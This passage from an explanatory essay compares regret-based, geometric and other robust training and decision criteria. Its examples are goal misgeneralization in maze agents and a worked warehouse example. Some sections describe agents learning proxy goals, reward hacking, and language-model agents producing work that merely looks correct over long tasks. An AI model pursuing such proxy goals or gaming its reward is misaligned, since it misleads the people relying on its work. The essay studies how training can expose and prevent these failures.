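None of this helps if the algorithm cannot reach a level that exposes the wrong goal. When q is zero and nothing can create such a level, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any level available for training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions.

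A designer can sometimes remove the ambiguity without knowing the proxy. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese, and ACCEL then found exposing levels and learned the right goal even when q was zero. But someone had to allow those edits. If every edit had left the cheese in the corner, ACCEL could not have found an exposing level, however it rearranged the walls.

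Where designers can vary the relevant feature during training, that simpler remedy may be enough. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level taught an agent to find coins throughout it. Small variations helped less in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

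The reward must also be right in the exposing levels, which are unusual situations where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something. Suppose that a programming error in one maze in 100,000 gives the mouse 10 points for pushing against a wall. The error would hardly affect average-case training, but a regret-based algorithm would find a large regret in that maze and train the mouse there repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest treating the goal as uncertain there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes related future work that would minimize the largest regret over a range of assumptions about how closely the specified reward tracks the true one.

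Finally, someone must be able to calculate the best achievable return, or at least estimate it without serious bias. For the cheese games, this required only finding the shortest path through a maze. For keys and chests, a program checked 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level. No comparable calculation exists for most real tasks, such as running a warehouse or answering a customer's email. ACCEL's perfect record with exact regret is therefore evidence of what the objective could achieve, but its result with estimated regret in the third game is a better guide to current practice.

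### When worst-case regret cannot fall

The second theorem also assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant about its level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how regret-based training can stall when the policy cannot.

In one example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with a goal hidden in one of the two arms. The agent earns 1 if it picks the correct arm and −1 otherwise. Its best policy is to guess, which gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes where regret is at most 0.9. An algorithm that always selects the levels with the highest regret will keep choosing T-mazes, so the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Its policy still satisfies minimax regret, because no policy can bring the largest regret below 1.

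Minimax-regret training can neglect levels where the agent could still improve, as happened in a game with 64 levers. One lever is correct, and the agent can see which one in only some levels. In those levels, pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess on a hidden level therefore has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is at most 2. Prioritized level replay with exact regret trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, and the agent failed to learn to pull the correct lever even when it was visible.

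Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. Once the policy has had time to settle on the highest-regret levels, the algorithm sets aside every level the agent cannot tell apart from them and looks for the highest regret among the rest. Later stages leave the policy's behavior in the earlier levels at least approximately unchanged, so the original guarantee still holds. In the lever game, ReMiDi pulled the correct lever every time it was visible. In a walking test with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 257, compared with −50 for ordinary regret-based training.

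Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to produce the problem, and they note that it had seldom mattered in earlier benchmarks, because in many of them one policy could do well on every level. Rough estimates of regret can also reduce the problem by accident, since they are not always highest on the levels where regret cannot be reduced. The problem will probably become more important as estimates improve and tasks become more complex.

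Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to policies that see only part of their level, but this version gives weaker protection against proxy goals. The permitted loss grows by the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the unavoidable regret in deployment. Suppose that the mouse must guess in some T-mazes, for a regret of 1, and that going to the corner gives a regret of at most 0.9 in ordinary mazes. Guessing in the T-mazes and always going to the corner in ordinary mazes is then an exactly optimal minimax-regret policy. A staged method such as ReMiDi could rule out this policy, because the ordinary mazes look different from the T-mazes.

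### Language-model agents

Language-model agents can also learn proxy goals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on feedback may reward work that merely looks correct, and that over a long task a small error in the goal can affect many actions before anyone notices. One proposed remedy is to score each step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that the scores would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective throughout a long task.

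Several recent methods search for difficult training tasks for such agents, but they do not use regret in Savage's sense. *GenEnv* (2025) trains a simulator to produce tasks that the agent completes at a chosen rate. *COvolve* (2026) uses a maximin objective. A language model writes both the environments and the policies, and selects new environments where the current mixture of policies has the lowest return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their mice against a return-minimizing adversary, about 80% of the adversary's stored mazes were unsolvable in most runs of the corner game, and the mice failed even on ordinary levels. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) presents environments that adapt to an agent's weaknesses as a direction for further development.

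*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing among sources of training data, such as coding or mathematics problems. The method favors the source with the highest recent loss, with a bonus for sources it has not sampled lately. The paper calls the objective minimax regret because it compares the worst source's loss with the lowest worst-source loss that any model could achieve. Unlike Savage's rule, the objective does not subtract the best achievable loss for each source separately. Suppose one source's loss is 2 and cannot fall further because its answers are noisy, while training could reduce another's from 1.5 to 0.5. The method would favor the first source, whereas Savage's rule would favor the second.

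Averaging over whole sources could also hide a proxy goal. If one problem in 10,000 exposes the goal and these problems are scattered among the sources, no source's average will change noticeably. A regret-based method for language models would have to score individual tasks and would need a credible estimate of the best possible answer to each.

The order of training may also matter. Developers train language models in several stages, and Brown and Young found that their maze agents still valued features of their first goal after a second stage rewarded a different one. A proxy goal learned early might therefore survive later regret-based training, unless that training included the tasks that expose it.

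## The criteria compared on one deployment problem

The criteria can recommend different policies for the same deployment. In the following example the numbers are invented, and the results come from direct calculation, not from a published study. A company runs all its warehouses with one policy and reinvests what it earns, so each month multiplies its capital by a growth factor. That factor depends on whether conditions in the month are ordinary, strained or of a rare and dangerous kind:

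| Policy | Ordinary (90%) | Strained (9%) | Rare (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| C | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Policy A earns the most in ordinary months but loses 99.9% of the capital in a rare bad month. Policy B rarely loses anything or gains much. Policy C earns slightly less than A in ordinary months and loses 20% of the capital in a rare bad month.

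| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.161 | 1.018 | 1.129 | A |
| Geometric mean | 1.089 | 1.017 | 1.126 | C |
| Entropic risk, a = 5 | 0.866 | 1.017 | 1.113 | C |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.810 | 0.995 | 0.935 | B |
| Maximin (lowest factor) | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.80 | B |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.949 | 0.18 | 0.15 | C |

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared such criteria on water-supply and flood-protection plans. They break each criterion into three steps: transform the outcomes (for example, into regrets), select which conditions to use, and combine the results. Two criteria are likely to disagree when these steps differ and no option is consistently better across the conditions. Here the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and entropic risk use all three conditions, CVaR uses the worst two, and maximin and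 minimax regret each use only one. If one policy had the highest factor in every condition, all six criteria would choose it.

Some of these choices depend on a parameter. CVaR selects B if the developer considers less than about the worst 15% of months, C between 15% and 35%, and A above that. Entropic risk selects C for any a between about 1.9 and 19, so the developer has more room for error in setting the parameter than with CVaR.

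The minimax-regret choice is close and depends on the scale used to measure regret. If we use the logarithm of the growth factor, the natural scale when returns multiply, the largest regret is 0.163 for B and 0.172 for C, so B is the minimax-regret choice.

C's higher geometric mean gives it an advantage over A only in the long run. A stays ahead until a rare month arrives. It has about a 90% chance of leading after 10 months and is more likely than not to still lead after 68. A company that compared the two policies in a one-year trial would probably conclude that A was better.

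The company could also run A in some warehouses and C in others. Suppose it puts a fraction f of its capital into A and the rest into C, and restores the split every month. The geometric mean is highest, at 1.139, when f is about 0.7. This is diversified bet-hedging, and its geometric mean is higher than that of C alone even though a rare month hurts both policies at once. But the company would lose 76% of its capital in such a month, compared with 20% under C.

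### Underestimating the rare condition

If the company believed instead that rare months make up only 0.1% of the total and ordinary ones 90.9%, A's geometric mean would rise to 1.161 and C's only to 1.130, so the geometric mean would now select A. The other five criteria would still select the same policies as before.

The reversal comes from how long A takes to recover after a rare month. A gains about 4.3% on C in an ordinary month and falls behind by a factor of 800 in a rare one, so making up the loss takes 157 ordinary months. If one month in 1,000 is rare, A usually has time to recover before the next one, but if one in 100 is rare, it usually doesn't. The two policies grow equally fast when the chance of a rare month is about 0.5%.

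Entropic risk also switches to A, but only when the chance falls below about 0.04%. Minimax regret still selects C because it doesn't use probabilities.

If the company believes the probability is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it picks A and its capital grows by 8.9% a month instead of 12.6%. The difference is the growth lost to wrong odds, as in Kelly's horse race. If it makes the opposite mistake and picks C when the probability is 0.1%, it loses nearly as much growth, getting 13.0% instead of 16.1%. The company therefore has little reason to err on the side of caution based on the growth rate alone. A better reason is that a company that has lost 99.9% of its capital may not be able to carry on, which the growth rate doesn't account for.

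The company would struggle to rule out the higher figure from its own records. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.5%, it would need about 600 months, or 50 years, of records with no rare month. If the true chance were 1%, the company would still have a 37% probability of seeing no rare month in 100 months.

AI developers have more data, but they need to estimate smaller probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models handle billions a day. Their method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extends it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of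 the true value. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but an error of a factor of ten is enough to change the choice between C and A.

Whether an estimate should err high or low depends on how much harm each error does. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were heavily penalized, while their own less biased method often did better when both errors counted about equally. They also warn that conditions can change after deployment, so a failure that was truly rare in testing may become common.

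Errors about the payoffs matter too. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) considers a stock that rises by half or falls by a third with equal probability, and a bond that pays 5% a round. The Kelly investor puts 20% of her wealth in the stock. If she wrongly believes that the stock will either triple or lose two-thirds, she puts in 46%. By direct calculation, her wealth then grows by 4.8% a round instead of 5.3%, which is less than the 5% she would earn by holding only the bond.

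In the warehouse example, a company that knew the 1% chance but believed A would keep 3% of its capital in a rare month, instead of 0.1%, would also switch to A under the geometric mean. Minimax regret is also vulnerable to errors about performance in a rare month. If C kept less than 77% of the capital in such a month, its largest regret would exceed B's and the rule would select B. A company that overestimated how much C would keep could therefore choose wrongly even if it knew how often rare months occur. The cautious birds that Haaland and Botero simulated were vulnerable in the same way, because their nests were too low once floods rose from 40% to 50% of the height of the reeds.

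### Would a geometric objective prevent goal misgeneralization?

The geometric mean penalizes near-total failure far more than the arithmetic mean does, so it might also help against proxy goals. To test this, suppose that the intended policy scores 1 in every training level. The proxy policy scores v in the share q of levels that expose the proxy goal and 1 in the others. Its shortfall under the average-case objective is

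1 − [(1 − q) + qv] = q(1 − v)

Under the geometric objective, measured as a difference in average logarithms, it is

0 − [(1 − q) ln 1 + q ln v] = q ln(1/v)

As in the theorem about average-case training, suppose that training may stop at any policy within a tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.01, the proxy policy remains acceptable up to these values of q:

| Proxy policy's score in exposing levels, v | Average-case objective | Geometric objective |
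|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.43% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 0.000001 | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| 0 | 1.0% | excluded at any positive q |

The geometric objective is only about five times stricter when v is 0.01. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even a v of one in a million raises that factor only to about 14.

The gain might be larger in practice, because the geometric objective also changes how much each level influences training. A small increase in v raises the average score by q times that increase, but it raises the average logarithm by q/v times that increase. When v is 0.01, an exposing level therefore counts 100 times as much as it does under the average-case objective, and levels that make up 0.2% of training have as much influence as if they made up about 17%. In the game with cheese in the corner, average-case training learned the right goal when about 10% of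 levels exposed the proxy. However, the extra influence shrinks as v rises, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test a geometric objective, so we don't know whether it would have corrected their mice.

When v is exactly zero, the geometric mean is 0 for the proxy policy and 1 for the intended policy, so the objective excludes the proxy however rare the exposing levels are. This protection disappears if training includes a single level that no policy can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled off. Every policy scores zero on that level and therefore has a geometric mean of zero, so the objective ranks the cheese-seeking mouse and the corner-seeking mouse equally. Maximin fails in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it permits goal misgeneralization when even the best policy does badly in some levels.

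Adding a small constant c to every score before taking the logarithm stops the unsolvable level from affecting the ranking, because that level then lowers every policy's total by the same amount. But it also makes the proxy policy's shortfall finite again, at q ln((1 + c)/c). With c = 0.01, the proxy is excluded only if more than about 0.22% of levels expose it, the same threshold as when v was 0.01. To exclude it when one level in 100,000 exposes it, c would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent.

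Regret avoids both problems if developers can measure it. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 − v in any level that exposes the proxy goal, however rare such levels are, and every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable level. With exact regret, the ACCEL algorithm learned the right goal when one level in 100,000 exposed the proxy.

Exact regret is seldom available, though. The estimate that Mead and colleagues propose can be high for an unsolvable level, so they set the score of any level the agent has never solved to zero. Their estimate therefore misses a wrong goal if the mouse has never reached the cheese, as do estimates based on an agent's best past return. A mouse with a 1% chance of reaching the cheese on each attempt would have a 63% chance of revealing the wrong goal within 100 attempts.

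Training with a geometric objective presents a similar difficulty. Even where the objective ranks the proxy policy last, an agent that never succeeds in an exposing level has no success to learn from. Under both objectives, the agent therefore needs some way to reach the cheese at least occasionally, such as a demonstration, a second agent with different habits or a program that solves the maze.

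### What each criterion needs and costs

Returning to the warehouses, the table sets out the information behind each choice and how much lower the chosen policy's growth factor is than A's in an ordinary month:

| Criterion | What the company must know | Cost in an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Average outcomes; small errors about rare months matter little | 0 |
| Geometric mean | The odds and severity of rare months, and that returns compound | 0.05 |
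| Entropic risk | The odds and outcomes, and a suitable a | 0.05 |
| CVaR | The odds and outcomes of the worst months, and what fraction to count | 0.18 |
| Maximin | A list of possible conditions and each policy's worst outcome | 0.18 |
| Minimax regret | A list of possible conditions and the best achievable outcome in each | 0.05 |

These monthly costs compound. Over ten ordinary months, A multiplies the company's capital by 6.2, C by 4.0 and B by only 1.2. In return, the company keeps 95% of its capital in a rare month under B, compared with 80% under C. If strained months stay at 9%, B grows faster than C in the long run only when rare months make up more than about 36% of all months. A company that chooses B when the chance of a rare month is 1% must therefore have some reason other than long-run growth, such as a debt that it could not repay after losing a fifth of its capital.

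McPhail and colleagues recommend choosing a criterion according to the harm failure would cause. For a city's water supply, they would give weight to extreme scenarios, because running out of water has severe consequences. But they suggest a criterion based on regret, which also counts excessive caution as a loss, if planners also worry about paying for unneeded reservoirs. In the warehouse example, B's largest regret comes from ordinary months, when it misses most of the growth that A achieves.
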